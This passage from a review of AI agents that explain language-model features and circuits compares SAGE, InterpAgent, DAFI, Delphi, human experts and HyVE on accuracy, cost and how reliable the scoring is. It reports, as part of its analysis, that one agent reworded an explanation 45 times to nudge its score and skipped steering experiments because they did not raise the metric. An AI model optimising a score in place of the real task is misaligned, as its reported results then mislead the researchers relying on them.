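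The second measure, predictive accuracy, is the average correlation in a version of OpenAI's simulation test, on texts that SAGE has not seen. These texts come from groups with high, medium and low activation. Each row of the table covers ten randomly chosen features:

| Target model | Layer | Generative: Neuronpedia | Generative: SAGE | Predictive: Neuronpedia | Predictive: SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
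| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| | 7 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| | 11 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| | 23 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| | 7 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| | 11 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| | 23 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| | 7 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| | 11 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
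| | 23 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Generative accuracy rose in all twelve rows, by between 29% and 458%. The largest percentages partly reflect low starting points. In layer 11 of Qwen3-4B, for example, the score nearly doubled, but more than three-quarters of the new sentences still failed. On average, generative accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.59 and predictive accuracy from 0.64 to 0.71. Each row has ten features, so a single feature going from 0 to 1 changes the row's generative accuracy by 0.1. Differences of 0.02 in predictive accuracy therefore mean little, but generative accuracy is unlikely to have risen in all twelve rows by luck.

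The "can't" feature suggests why the two measures differ. A model given the explanation "negative contractions" will write some sentences with "won't" and "don't", which will fail to activate the feature, while a model given "can't" will mostly succeed. But if the texts in the predictive test mostly contain "can't", as texts that activate this feature probably do, both explanations identify the right token and get similar scores.

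Generative accuracy also closely resembles the test that SAGE applies during its own loop. In both cases, a model writes text from an explanation and code checks whether the feature activates. SAGE keeps explanations that pass, so they are likely to do well when another model repeats the test. The gain is still real, because the sentences in the final test are new. But Neuronpedia's method had one attempt and received no test results. A fairer comparison would let a pipeline write ten labels, try a few sentences for each and keep the best. Without this, it is hard to know whether SAGE does better because it uses test results to revise its explanations or simply because it has more attempts.

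Generative accuracy also does not penalise an explanation for being too narrow. For the imaginary feature 4,217, which activates on any cancelled plan, "events cancelled because of bad weather" would get a perfect score, because every new story about a rained-off match would activate the feature. SAGE's rule for accepting an explanation does not penalise narrowness either, although its prompts ask for some negative controls, which help to catch this error. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats every description as a hypothesis to test on new positive examples and "hard negatives", or near misses.

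Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, ran a test of this kind on SAGE's explanations of 100 features of Gemma 2 2B. For each explanation, a language model wrote texts that should activate the feature and near misses that should not. The features activated on 84.6% of the first group and 27.2% of the near misses. The activations on near misses are consistent with some explanations being too narrow.

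Liu and colleagues also counted the tokens used, about 796,000 per feature. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* reports 727 tokens for a one-shot label, roughly a thousandth as many, though the two counts come from different set-ups. When Han and colleagues raised the number of starting explanations from 5 to 15, predictive accuracy rose only slightly, from 0.648 to 0.667.

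### InterpAgent: finding features and explaining them

SAGE needs someone to choose a feature first. InterpAgent, which its developers described in May 2026, can also start from a topic, such as Spanish or Python code. A supervising model coordinates two coupled loops, FeatureFinder and FeatureExplainer.

FeatureFinder mostly uses ordinary statistics. Given prompts sorted into groups, it measures every feature's activation on every prompt and tests whether each feature activates more in one group than in the others. It corrects for the thousands of comparisons this involves and discards features whose difference is small. A language model then checks the remaining candidates for relevance. For Semitic languages, it kept six of 3,394 candidates.

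The developers also applied FeatureFinder to the neurons of a small model trained on Python code, where other researchers had spent about a day identifying four important neurons by hand. FeatureFinder found two of the four in under two minutes. One of the two it missed responds to both single and double quotation marks, so its activations did not distinguish between the groups of prompts. The comparison is useful evidence because the researchers had worked independently. However, the statistical code found the neurons and would have done so without a supervising model.

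FeatureExplainer is a staged loop like SAGE's. It starts with a one-shot label, writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 that should not, measures the activations and revises the explanation. Seven metrics then rank the candidates:

- detection;
- fuzzing;
- the difference between a model's ratings of how well activating and non-activating texts fit the explanation;
- the same comparison using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning;
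- a statistical test of whether activations are higher on the activating texts;
- Cohen's d, the size of that difference in standard deviations;
- a model's overall rating of the explanation.

Code ranks the candidates on each metric and averages the ranks:

r̄(h) = (r₁(h) + r₂(h) + … + r₇(h)) / 7

InterpAgent selects the explanation h with the lowest average. If several different explanations do about equally well, it reports them all and marks the feature as responding to more than one thing. Steering is available on request but does not normally count towards the ranking.

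Not all of the seven metrics are good tests. InterpAgent's version of fuzzing highlights one or two random tokens in an activating text and counts how often the model agrees that they caused the activation. A model that always agrees would give every explanation a perfect score. Delphi's version includes wrong highlights to catch this.

### Did refinement beat the one-shot label?

The developers compared each one-shot label with up to four refined versions and recorded which came first in the ranking. The figures for the first two models are averages over two layers:

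| Model writing the explanations | One-shot label won | A refined version won | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.6% | 63.5% | 1,600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 79.2% | 300 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.7% | 83.3% | 60 |

The developers take this as evidence that refinement consistently improves on the one-shot label. But with one original and four refined versions, a random ranking would put a refined version first 80% of the time. Gemini's refined versions won at almost exactly that rate, and Claude's won on 50 of 60 features, where chance would give 48. GPT-4o mini's refined versions did far worse than chance, and its one-shot label won more often than any single refined version. The chance level would be lower for any features where the loop stopped early and produced fewer versions, but these figures still do not show that refinement helped. Comparing the first and last versions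 directly, with a chance level of 50%, would be a much better test.

Individual examples give mixed evidence. The one-shot label for one feature described "knowledge and understanding" of technology but missed that the activating texts were in informal French. All four refined versions mentioned French and ranked above the original. But two of them, with nearly the same wording, had Cohen's d values of 2.53 and −0.72. The negative value means that the control texts activated the feature more than the texts that were supposed to activate it. A score that changes this much with a small change of wording, or with a new set of test texts, is an unreliable basis for ranking labels.

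For another feature, the one-shot label mentioned medical research. The four refined versions drifted towards pharmacology, geometry and Spanish word forms, and all ranked below the original. FeatureFinder's description, "coding snippets and equations", ranked first.

InterpAgent costs much less than SAGE but more than one-shot labeling. With GPT-4o mini, it used 13 model calls and about 16,900 tokens per feature, compared with one call for the one-shot label. It took about three minutes instead of seven seconds and cost 34 times as much. The price was $0.006 per feature, or about $6 for 1,000 features. The developers estimate that 1,000 features would cost $124 with GPT-5.4.

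### Who makes the decisions

InterpAgent's developers call it autonomous and say it has no fixed workflow, because users can run discovery, explanation or both. However, the user makes that choice. The supervising model's published prompt lists four ways to combine the two parts and includes the instruction "NEVER create or invent new tasks on your own". FeatureFinder's prompt forbids any processing beyond the listed steps, and FeatureExplainer's allows only tasks that someone has explicitly requested. The user also has to supply the sorted prompts, although the paper's summary describes an agent that generates them.

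| Decision | FIND's agent and MAIA | SAGE | InterpAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to study | People | People | The user chooses a topic or feature; code and a model narrow down the candidates |
| Which experiment to run | The agent | Code sets the type of test, the model writes the text | Code sets the type of test, the model writes the texts |
| What to do after a result | The agent | The model chooses one of four outcomes | The model revises the explanation |
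| When to stop | The agent, sometimes up to a limit | The model, up to limits on turns and reviews | Code, at score thresholds or a limit on rounds |
| Whether to accept the conclusion | The agent, then any reader | The model, then any reader | A ranking on seven metrics, then any reader |

By this measure, the two older systems were more autonomous. MAIA could decide to edit an image, generate a new one or go back to the original examples. SAGE and InterpAgent use better language models but give them fewer choices.

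### More freedom on the same features

Liu and colleagues compared SAGE with their own system, DAFI, which gives the model somewhat more freedom. DAFI explains what activates a feature, what the feature promotes in the output and how the two are connected. Code divides this work into nine steps. After each round, the agent decides which part of the explanation to improve, changes its tools' settings and reruns only the necessary steps, for up to ten rounds.

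This freedom can help the agent find activating inputs that an initial search misses. For one feature, DAFI tried nearly 256,000 tokens one at a time, and none of them activated it. The agent then put the word "Despite" in front of a random sample of tokens and found four that did. A full search with the same prefix found 39, including "flawless" and "soundness". But the agent ordered extra searches for only 5 of 100 features in that experiment.

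Liu and colleagues also gave DAFI's nine steps to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, and told it that there was no fixed recipe for dealing with failures. The same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, powered both systems. Claude Code worked on 25 features, while the other rows cover 100:

| System | Activated on texts that should activate it | Inactive on near misses | Tokens per feature |
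|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 84.6% | 72.8% | 0.80 million |
| DAFI, before revision | 83.8% | 80.4% | not reported |
| DAFI, after revision | 91.6% | 91.2% | 0.76 million |
| Claude Code, limited budget | 84.0% | 84.0% | 3.08 million |
| Claude Code, no limit | 97.6% | 90.7% | 13.30 million |

DAFI's first explanations did better on near misses than SAGE's final ones. DAFI chooses each first explanation from several candidates, so these are not plain one-shot labels, but the result suggests that SAGE's many rounds add less than the comparison with Neuronpedia implies. DAFI's final scores warrant the same caution as SAGE's, because its agent sees those scores and revises its explanations until they pass.

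With no budget limit, Claude Code was slightly better than DAFI at describing what activates a feature and worse at describing what the feature promotes, and it used more than 17 times as many tokens. With a limited budget, only 2 of its 25 explanations passed all of the tests, compared with 19 without the limit.

DAFI also saves a note on what worked after each successful revision, and reusing these notes improved its explanations. On 50 features it had not seen, the share of explanations that passed every test rose from 58% to 92% as it built up notes from 120 other features. Most of the gain came from the first 20 of those features.

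## A pipeline, an agent and human experts on the same 27 features

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared the Delphi pipeline with an open-ended agent and with experienced interpretability researchers on the same 27 features of Gemma 2 2B. They did this in a project for the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a research programme in AI alignment, and published the results on the forum LessWrong. Neither SAGE's developers nor InterpAgent's compared their system with human experts.

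### Where Delphi's explanations failed

The project began as a search for Delphi's weak points. Parkhamchuk and Payne took the first 50 features of an autoencoder for layer 20, which has about 16,000 features in all. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote the explanations through Delphi. The researchers then judged each one against five criteria of their own. An explanation should:

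- account for most of the feature's activations;
- take no more than two short sentences;
- hold up against edge cases and weak activations;
- make clear where the feature's scope ends;
- mention any clear effect on the target model's output.

Nineteen of the 50 explanations (38%) failed:

| Type of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Feature 20: long lists of tokens, with no mention of a paragraph-break pattern |
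| Missed an effect on the output | 7 | Feature 11: a description of input texts, when the feature anticipates words related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | Feature 36: "short substrings", when the feature activates on tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | Feature 44: 89 words listing weekday and time tokens, when the pattern is times and dates in event announcements |

With only 50 features, the true failure rate could plausibly be between a quarter and a half. The rate also depends on the criteria. Delphi doesn't look at the tokens that a feature promotes, so it has little chance of meeting the last criterion. Without the seven failures on that criterion, the rate would be 24%. The pipeline that Gur-Arieh and colleagues built does use promoted tokens, so this is a limitation of Delphi and not of fixed pipelines in general, although Parkhamchuk and Payne say that all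 current automated methods get such features wrong.

The post calls the first type of failure a lack of "sensitivity" and wrongly cites Tian and colleagues as finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity. Most of the features they tested scored well. Tian and colleagues were also measuring the features themselves, whereas Parkhamchuk and Payne were judging explanations.

### An agent with a researcher's tools

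The agent, which also ran on Haiku, had tools chosen to address these failures. It could:

- fetch texts from any band of activation strength, or texts that do not activate the feature;
- look up the tokens that the feature promotes;
- steer the target model with the feature;
- write new texts to test a hypothesis;
- score a draft explanation;
- save observations and retrieve them later.

Parkhamchuk and Payne found the hypothesis tester the most useful tool. The agent could use it to write texts that should activate a feature, texts that should not, pairs that differ in a single element, or texts designed to disprove the current explanation. For one feature that seemed to be about video, the agent wrote sentences about music videos. The feature did not activate on them, which suggested that it responds to recorded evidence rather than video in general.

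People chose the features. The agent had more freedom than SAGE because it chose its own experiments and follow-ups. It also had an advantage over Delphi because it could check its score and try again.

Giving the agent this freedom cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. At those prices, explaining all 16,000 or so features in the autoencoder would cost between about $6,200 and $27,000, far more than the $200 that Paulo and colleagues estimated for a million one-shot explanations. Parkhamchuk and Payne considered giving the agent a programming notebook with full access to the autoencoder, but decided this would be slower, more expensive and harder to debug.

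### The results

Haiku also did the scoring. Parkhamchuk and Payne used detection, fuzzing and Delphi's embedding score, for which a small model turns the explanation and each text into a vector. Paulo and colleagues define this score as the probability that a random activating text is closer to the explanation than a random non-activating one.

| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
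|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The experts averaged 67.6%, far behind the other two methods. The post's summary lists 58% for them, but that is their detection score, while the figures for the other two methods are averages. The experts came first on only one of the 27 features, so the difference is not due to luck.

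Almost all of the gap between the experts and the other methods comes from detection and fuzzing, where Haiku has to apply the explanation as a rule. On the embedding score, which compares general meaning, the experts were within two points of the other methods. They had apparently usually identified the right subject, but Haiku could not use their explanations to sort the texts.

The gap between Delphi and the agent is much harder to interpret. Each won 13 features, and their averages differ by 2.2 points. Van der Ben and colleagues found that detection scores vary considerably between random draws of texts, so another draw could easily produce a different winner.

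*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) gives two more reasons for caution. Chen used a simulation test to compare rival explanations of 49 features, and the best explanation differed between two halves of the same set of texts for 25% to 31% of the features. Chen also found that Delphi's current code reuses a random seed, so 10 of the 50 test examples for each feature had already been shown to the explaining model. If Parkhamchuk and Payne's version did the same, Delphi's scores may be slightly too high. An overlap of that size could matter for a two-point gap, but not for the experts' 27-point deficit on detection.

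Chen also found a flaw in Delphi's fuzzing test, but it probably did not affect the result. The test's code highlights a token at the same position in every non-activating text. On items that Chen built with this code, a rule that used only that position and ignored the explanation was right about 98% of the time. If Haiku had relied on this cue, the experts' explanations would have scored well too, but their fuzzing score was only 58.9%.

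### Why careful explanations scored badly

The experts used Neuronpedia, tested their own prompts and steered the target model. They wrote their explanations to meet the five criteria, not to get a high score, and Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that this is why the experts scored badly. A feature's strongest activations often suggest a neat pattern, but the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of the total, are much noisier. An explanation that covers the weaker activations needs qualifications, which make it harder for a scoring model to apply.

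Feature 1 is the clearest example. Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's explanation, which scored 59%, was that the feature activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". Any text that contains "so far" fits both explanations, and a random non-activating text will rarely contain "thus far" or "to date". A careful reader should therefore have scored about as well with either one, so Haiku must have misapplied the longer version. The wording may have confused it, because the explanation describes individual tokens while detection involves judging whole texts. Scoring a simpler version, such as "the phrases 'so far', 'thus far' and 'to date'", would show how much of the gap was due to wording.

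The result for feature 7 is more ambiguous. The expert's explanation, grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, worked well in manual tests but scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, where guessing would give about 50%. Haiku should have scored close to chance if it couldn't use the explanation, so scores this low mean that its judgements were systematically the wrong way round. Haiku may have misunderstood "nonstandard", or the explanation may have fitted the expert's own prompts better than it fitted ordinary text, but the scores alone don't show which.

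The expert wrote that feature 11 anticipates a next token related to applications. This explanation scored 55% on detection, against 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input texts. Explaining what a feature does to the output does little to help the scoring model recognise the texts that activate it. Parkhamchuk and Payne call Delphi's explanation wrong, but "incomplete" would be fairer, since the explanation predicts quite well where the feature activates.

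Delphi's developers had already proposed a test for explanations like the expert's. In intervention scoring, the target model continues a set of prompts normally and again with the feature's activation altered. The score is

S = average of [log p(z | altered text) − log p(z | normal text)]

where z is the explanation and p is the probability that a scoring model gives it after reading the text. If amplifying feature 11 fills the target model's output with words about applications, the expert's explanation becomes easier to guess and S rises. Parkhamchuk and Payne did not include this test in their averages, so what the experts learned from steering could not improve their scores.

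### What the agent did with its freedom

The agent corrected some of Delphi's mistakes. Delphi had attributed feature 6 to the preposition "on", and the agent found that the feature responds to nouns related to television. For feature 20, it dropped Delphi's lists of tokens and identified paragraph breaks instead. Both examples come from runs on features that Delphi was known to have failed on, so they show that the agent can correct Delphi but not how often it does. Parkhamchuk and Payne also found the agent's explanations shorter and easier to read than Delphi's. When the agent was wrong, it tended to be too specific, whereas Delphi tended to be vague.

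The agent began well on feature 7. It hypothesized that the feature responded to several unrelated things, and it tested four theories in five rounds. It then reworded its explanation 45 times to try to improve the score by 2%, without running another experiment.

Chance alone could produce a gain of that size. If all 45 versions were equally good and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score would be, on average, about 2.2 points above the true value. The actual errors may well have been larger, because van der Ben and colleagues found that fuzzing scores are sensitive to wording.

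In long runs, which used between 60,000 and 350,000 tokens, the agent also lost track of early observations and often left them out of its final explanation. In several runs it found the right explanation partway through, kept revising and ended with a worse one. At other times it kept refining a bad hypothesis when it should have started again. The tools for saving and retrieving observations helped the agent keep track of them, and Parkhamchuk and Payne report that explanations consistently improved when it reviewed its notes before writing.

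The agent rarely used the steering tool, which was meant to catch the seven failures in which Delphi had missed an effect on the output. Parkhamchuk and Payne's explanation is that steering results do not improve detection or fuzzing scores. The agent could choose any experiment, but it also had a tool for measuring its performance, and steering did not help by that measure.

The scores influenced the developers too. As they revised the agent's instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's, because those scored well. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) explains why such pressure can make explanations worse. Detection does not check whether an explanation distinguishes a feature from others in the dictionary, so a generic explanation that fits several features can score as well as one that identifies the right feature. Optimizing for the score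 therefore tends to produce generic explanations.

Parkhamchuk and Payne also wrote a simple script that tried several explanation strategies on each feature and kept the explanation with the highest score. It outperformed both Delphi and the full agent. SAGE's evaluation lacked this comparison with a fixed pipeline that gets several attempts. The result suggests that extra attempts are enough to raise these scores, even without any freedom to choose experiments. However, picking the highest of several noisy scores raises the result somewhat by luck, so only a second test on new texts could show how much of the script's advantage was real.

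### A weak agent, difficult features or a poor score

Parkhamchuk and Payne consider whether their agent was not good enough. Its forgetfulness and its 45 rewordings are certainly signs of weakness, and a larger model than Haiku might have done better. But a stronger model with the same scoring tool might only be better at raising the score.

They lean towards another explanation, which is that the features set a ceiling. Some features may have no clean one-sentence explanation, so every method would get stuck at about the same level. To test this, they grouped the features by token concentration:

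concentration = activations on the most common token / all activations

A feature that activates almost only on "so" would be close to 1. The "best" column gives the average of the highest score that any of the three methods achieved on each feature:

| Concentration | Features | Best | Delphi | Agent | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 91.6% | 89.5% | 91.6% | 70.0% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 89.3% | 87.2% | 83.1% | 70.2% |
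| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 79.0% | 77.6% | 75.6% | 67.0% |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 76.7% | 76.2% | 74.2% | 59.5% |

Scores fall as features become more diffuse, so some features are probably harder to explain than others. This would also explain the strong correlation (0.81) between Delphi's scores and the agent's, which Parkhamchuk and Payne interpret as evidence that the two converged on a similar style. The table also shows that the agent beat Delphi only on the most concentrated features, where follow-up experiments should be least necessary. That group has only five features, so this may be chance.

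These results don't establish a ceiling, and Parkhamchuk and Payne themselves describe their evidence for one as weak. The best of three attempts is only a lower limit on what is possible, and the script's higher average shows there was room for improvement. The experts' low scores aren't evidence of a ceiling either, because the experts weren't trying to score well. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* provides some evidence against a ceiling. Its agents also tested their explanations on new texts, and on hard-to-interpret features their prediction accuracy was 7.7% higher than that of existing methods. One feature that had seemed opaque turned out to activate on tokens that express conceptual parallelism.

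The remaining possibility is that the scores cannot detect when an explanation is better. Features 1 and 11 and the experts' good result on the embedding score support this. It is the most convincing reading of the experts' results, but it assumes that their explanations were better. Parkhamchuk and Payne chose the criteria, the experts wrote to meet them, and no independent readers compared the explanations without knowing who wrote them. Haiku also wrote two of the three sets of explanations and scored all three, so it may have worked better with explanations in its own style.

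The study therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that, on one layer of one small target model, an agent running on Haiku cost far more than one-shot explanation and did not improve the detection or fuzzing scores. It is still unclear whether the agent's explanations were more useful to people, or whether a better agent would have beaten Delphi.

### Why SAGE's result was different

SAGE roughly doubled generative accuracy, which seems hard to reconcile with an agent that gained nothing, but the studies differ in several ways. Han and colleagues used GPT-5, a much stronger model than Haiku. Their baseline of one-shot explanations used only top-activating texts, while Delphi normally samples weaker activations too, so it is probably harder to beat.

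The choice of test may matter most. In the layer of Gemma 2 2B closest to the one Parkhamchuk and Payne studied, SAGE doubled generative accuracy but raised predictive accuracy by only 0.03. Predictive accuracy, detection and fuzzing all rely on existing texts, and neither system's extra experiments improved its scores much on tests of this kind.

Parkhamchuk and Payne did not measure generative accuracy, but their agent might have done better on it, judging by feature 6. A model told that this feature responds to "on" will write sentences about books on tables and cats on roofs, and few of those should activate a feature for television.

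## Explaining circuits with and without an agent

Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent had tools that Delphi lacked, so their study couldn't isolate the effect of autonomy. Haklay and colleagues came closer in March 2026. They had Claude Opus 4.1 explain the same circuits in two arrangements, with the same kinds of tool in both. Claude worked as an open-ended agent in the first arrangement, and in the second it wrote one-shot explanations from a standard set of experiments that code had already run.

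Explaining circuits ought to suit an agent. An attention head's role depends on which tokens it attends to, what it copies from them and what later components do with the result, so one finding often suggests the next experiment.

### The same tools in two arrangements

Haklay and colleagues chose six circuits that other researchers had already analysed by hand. The published analyses sort the components of each circuit into groups with a shared role:

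| Task | What the target model must predict | Target model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Who receives the drink: Mary or John | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | An end year later than the start year | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Acronyms | The last letter of a three-letter acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
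| Coloured objects | The colour of one object in a list | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | What a particular box contains | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

Both systems received the list of components and had to explain what each one does. They had four tools:

- attention patterns, which show how strongly a head attends to each earlier token;
- the logit lens, which converts a component's output into probabilities for the next token and so shows which words it promotes;
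- activation patching;
- a function that lists the position of every token, so that the other tools can target the right one.

The agent started with attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten prompts. After each batch of results, it wrote two to five hypotheses and designed experiments to choose between them, often using new prompts it wrote itself. Its instructions required it to use patching at some point, but it decided when it had enough evidence to stop. It made 6,382 tool calls in total, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component.

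For the one-shot system, code ran all the tools on ten prompts and drew the second prompts for patching at random from the task's dataset. Claude therefore had causal evidence in both systems, but in the one-shot system nobody had chosen the prompts to test a particular idea. In both systems, a separate call to Claude then grouped the explained components without running more experiments.

Haklay and colleagues compared the results with the published analyses in three ways. For component functionality accuracy, GPT-5 reads the explanation of one component and picks the published description that fits it best. The score is the share of components for which it picks the right one. Cluster functionality accuracy applies the same test to the groups that the system formed:

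accuracy = (1/m) Σⱼ (correctly matched components in group j / all components in group j)

where m is the number of groups. Suppose a system puts four heads in one group, and GPT-5 matches the group's explanation to the published "name mover" role. If three of the four are published name movers, the group scores 0.75.

Component assignment accuracy is the share of components that fall in matching groups after code pairs the system's groups with the published groups to maximize agreement. The explanations don't affect this score.

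Each system analysed every component three times and grouped each set of explanations five times. Both came fairly close to the published analyses but did not consistently match them. The agent did about as well as the one-shot system.

A published record of one run suggests a reason. The agent was studying head 9.9 of GPT-2 Small (layer 9, head 9), which copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. The results it received at the start already showed the head attending to the recipient, with weights of 0.81 to 0.87 in three examples, and strongly promoting the recipient's name. The agent's first hypothesis was therefore close to the published answer before it had run any experiments. It then tried other verbs, a different order of names, groups of three people and sentences about companies, and concluded that the head works only for human names. If other runs went the same way,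 the agent's experiments mostly refined an answer that the one-shot system could also reach.

### Problems with the published answers

The agent's extra conclusion about human names could not improve its score because the published description of head 9.9 doesn't mention such a limit. GPT-5 only judged which published role the explanation resembled. It did not check the additional claims, so a false one probably wouldn't have changed the score either. Haklay and colleagues consider the agent's ability to test and revise a hypothesis a key advantage, but their three measures compare only final answers.

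Some of the published answers are also doubtful, so an agent could lose points for an accurate report. One paper describes head 2.6 of Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, which should attend mainly to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

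The entity-tracking circuit has a similar problem on a larger scale. Its published analysis puts 40 heads in one group that supposedly fetches the object in the right box. On 500 prompts, head 18.3 fitted this description well, attending most strongly to the correct object 89% of the time and promoting a wrong object only 2% of the time. But head 14.13 attended most strongly to the correct object only 2% of the time, and head 24.5 promoted a wrong object 66% of the time. Both systems had given some heads in this group other roles, which the scoring counts as mistakes.

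### What Claude already knew

Claude may also have learned some of the answers during training. Haklay and colleagues asked it about the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small without giving it experimental results or web access. It listed the heads by layer and number, including all three that copy the recipient's name and all four that keep those heads from attending to the giver's name. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

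This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned during its analyses that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the published terms. One explanation from the one-shot system, however, called head 9.9 a "name mover". Neither system reproduced the published analysis perfectly, even though Claude could recite much of it.

Claude did not recognise the entity-tracking circuit, but it could still guess roughly how such a circuit would work. It proposed that early heads link each object to its box and that later heads look up the box in the question and copy its contents. The task can be done in only a limited number of sensible ways, so a well-informed guess can score points without any evidence.

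Memory and guesswork make the comparison between the two systems less informative. If Claude can recall or guess much of the answer, both systems will score well and extra experiments will add little. The systems might therefore have tied more because these circuits are well known than because autonomy adds little value.

To find out whether Claude was using the experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues gradually corrupted the results for the indirect-object task:

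noisy result = (1 − α) · original result + α · shuffled result

The results are intact at α = 0 and completely shuffled at α = 1. Both systems did much worse once α rose above 0.7. Accuracy should have barely changed if Claude were simply reciting the published analysis, so both systems were relying at least partly on the results.

Below that level, accuracy hardly fell. The model might have been using memory, but the original pattern may also have survived the noise. Suppose a head gives the recipient's name an attention weight of 0.87. At α = 0.7, the name keeps about 0.26 and a random token gets about 0.61. If the shuffling differs from prompt to prompt, the random token will change too, but the name will still stand out across ten prompts. The test also can't show how much memory helped when the results were intact, because a model might use what it remembers until the evidence plainly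 contradicts it.

### Swapping heads to test the groups

Haklay and colleagues also developed a measure that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the target model's predictions largely unchanged. A head has one set of weights that determines where it attends (its KQ circuit) and another that determines what it copies from there (its OV circuit). The researchers swap each set separately and calculate

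distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the next-token probabilities change after a swap, and is zero if they stay the same. The researchers average the distances over 40 prompts. They then give each grouping a silhouette score, which for a single head is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the head's average distance to the rest of its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. The average of s over all heads is close to 1 if the groups are tight and well separated, and negative if heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

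| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent, average | Agent, best | One-shot, average | One-shot, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

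The table omits the greater-than task because all its heads belong to one published group, so there is no other group to compare them with.

Both systems beat random grouping on every task, but their averages were usually well below the experts' scores. The agent averaged higher on the two indirect-object tasks, and the one-shot system averaged higher on the other three. Only the gap in entity tracking, where the one-shot system was slightly ahead, was larger than the normal variation between runs. Autonomy therefore showed no consistent benefit on the new measure either, and this time flaws in the published answers cannot be the reason.

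In four of the five tasks, the best run of at least one system equalled or beat the experts. Picking the best of fifteen groupings involves some luck, but the swap measure could help a researcher choose one when there is no published answer. In four tasks, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree better with the experts, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.74. For Pythia, the correlation was only 0.03.

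The measure covers only attention heads. It tests the groups but not the explanations, so a system could group the right heads together and still describe their role wrongly. The experts' grouping for coloured objects scored just 0.02, so either the published groups are not very distinct or swapping weights doesn't detect what distinguishes them.

### HyVE and circuits with known answers

Purpose-built circuits are another way to avoid both memorized and doubtful answers. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark of 84 small circuits of this kind with 163 components, and HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), a system for explaining them.

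The circuits come from InterpBench, an earlier collection. Its developers compiled short programs for tasks such as counting and sorting into transformers, the type of network behind language models. They then retrained these networks so that their weights looked more natural while each component kept its original function. Each program therefore specifies what every component of its network should do. Khan and colleagues left out InterpBench's two indirect-object circuits because a model might have memorized the published analysis.

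One of the circuits computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Given "c, x, a", it should output 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An MLP in the first layer detects whether each token is "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages these signals.

HyVE studies one component at a time. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model, it handled the MLP in this circuit as follows:

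1. **Observe.** Claude wrote code to compare the MLP's outputs for different tokens. The output for "x" was far from the others (a distance of about 2.65), while the outputs for the remaining letters were nearly identical (0.04 to 0.07).
2. **Hypothesise.** Claude proposed that the MLP detects "x".
3. **Validate.** It replaced the MLP's output for "x" with its output for another letter, and vice versa. The target model behaved almost exactly as if the token itself had changed.

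If the test had refuted the hypothesis, HyVE would have returned to the second stage with a record of the failed idea. After studying every component, the model tags each one with one of five broad roles, briefly describes what it does and infers the task of the whole circuit. HyVE withholds the roles until this point so that they don't influence the hypotheses.

### How good were the explanations?

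Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. Code checked the tags. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the descriptions of components and tasks, and the lower of their two scores counted.

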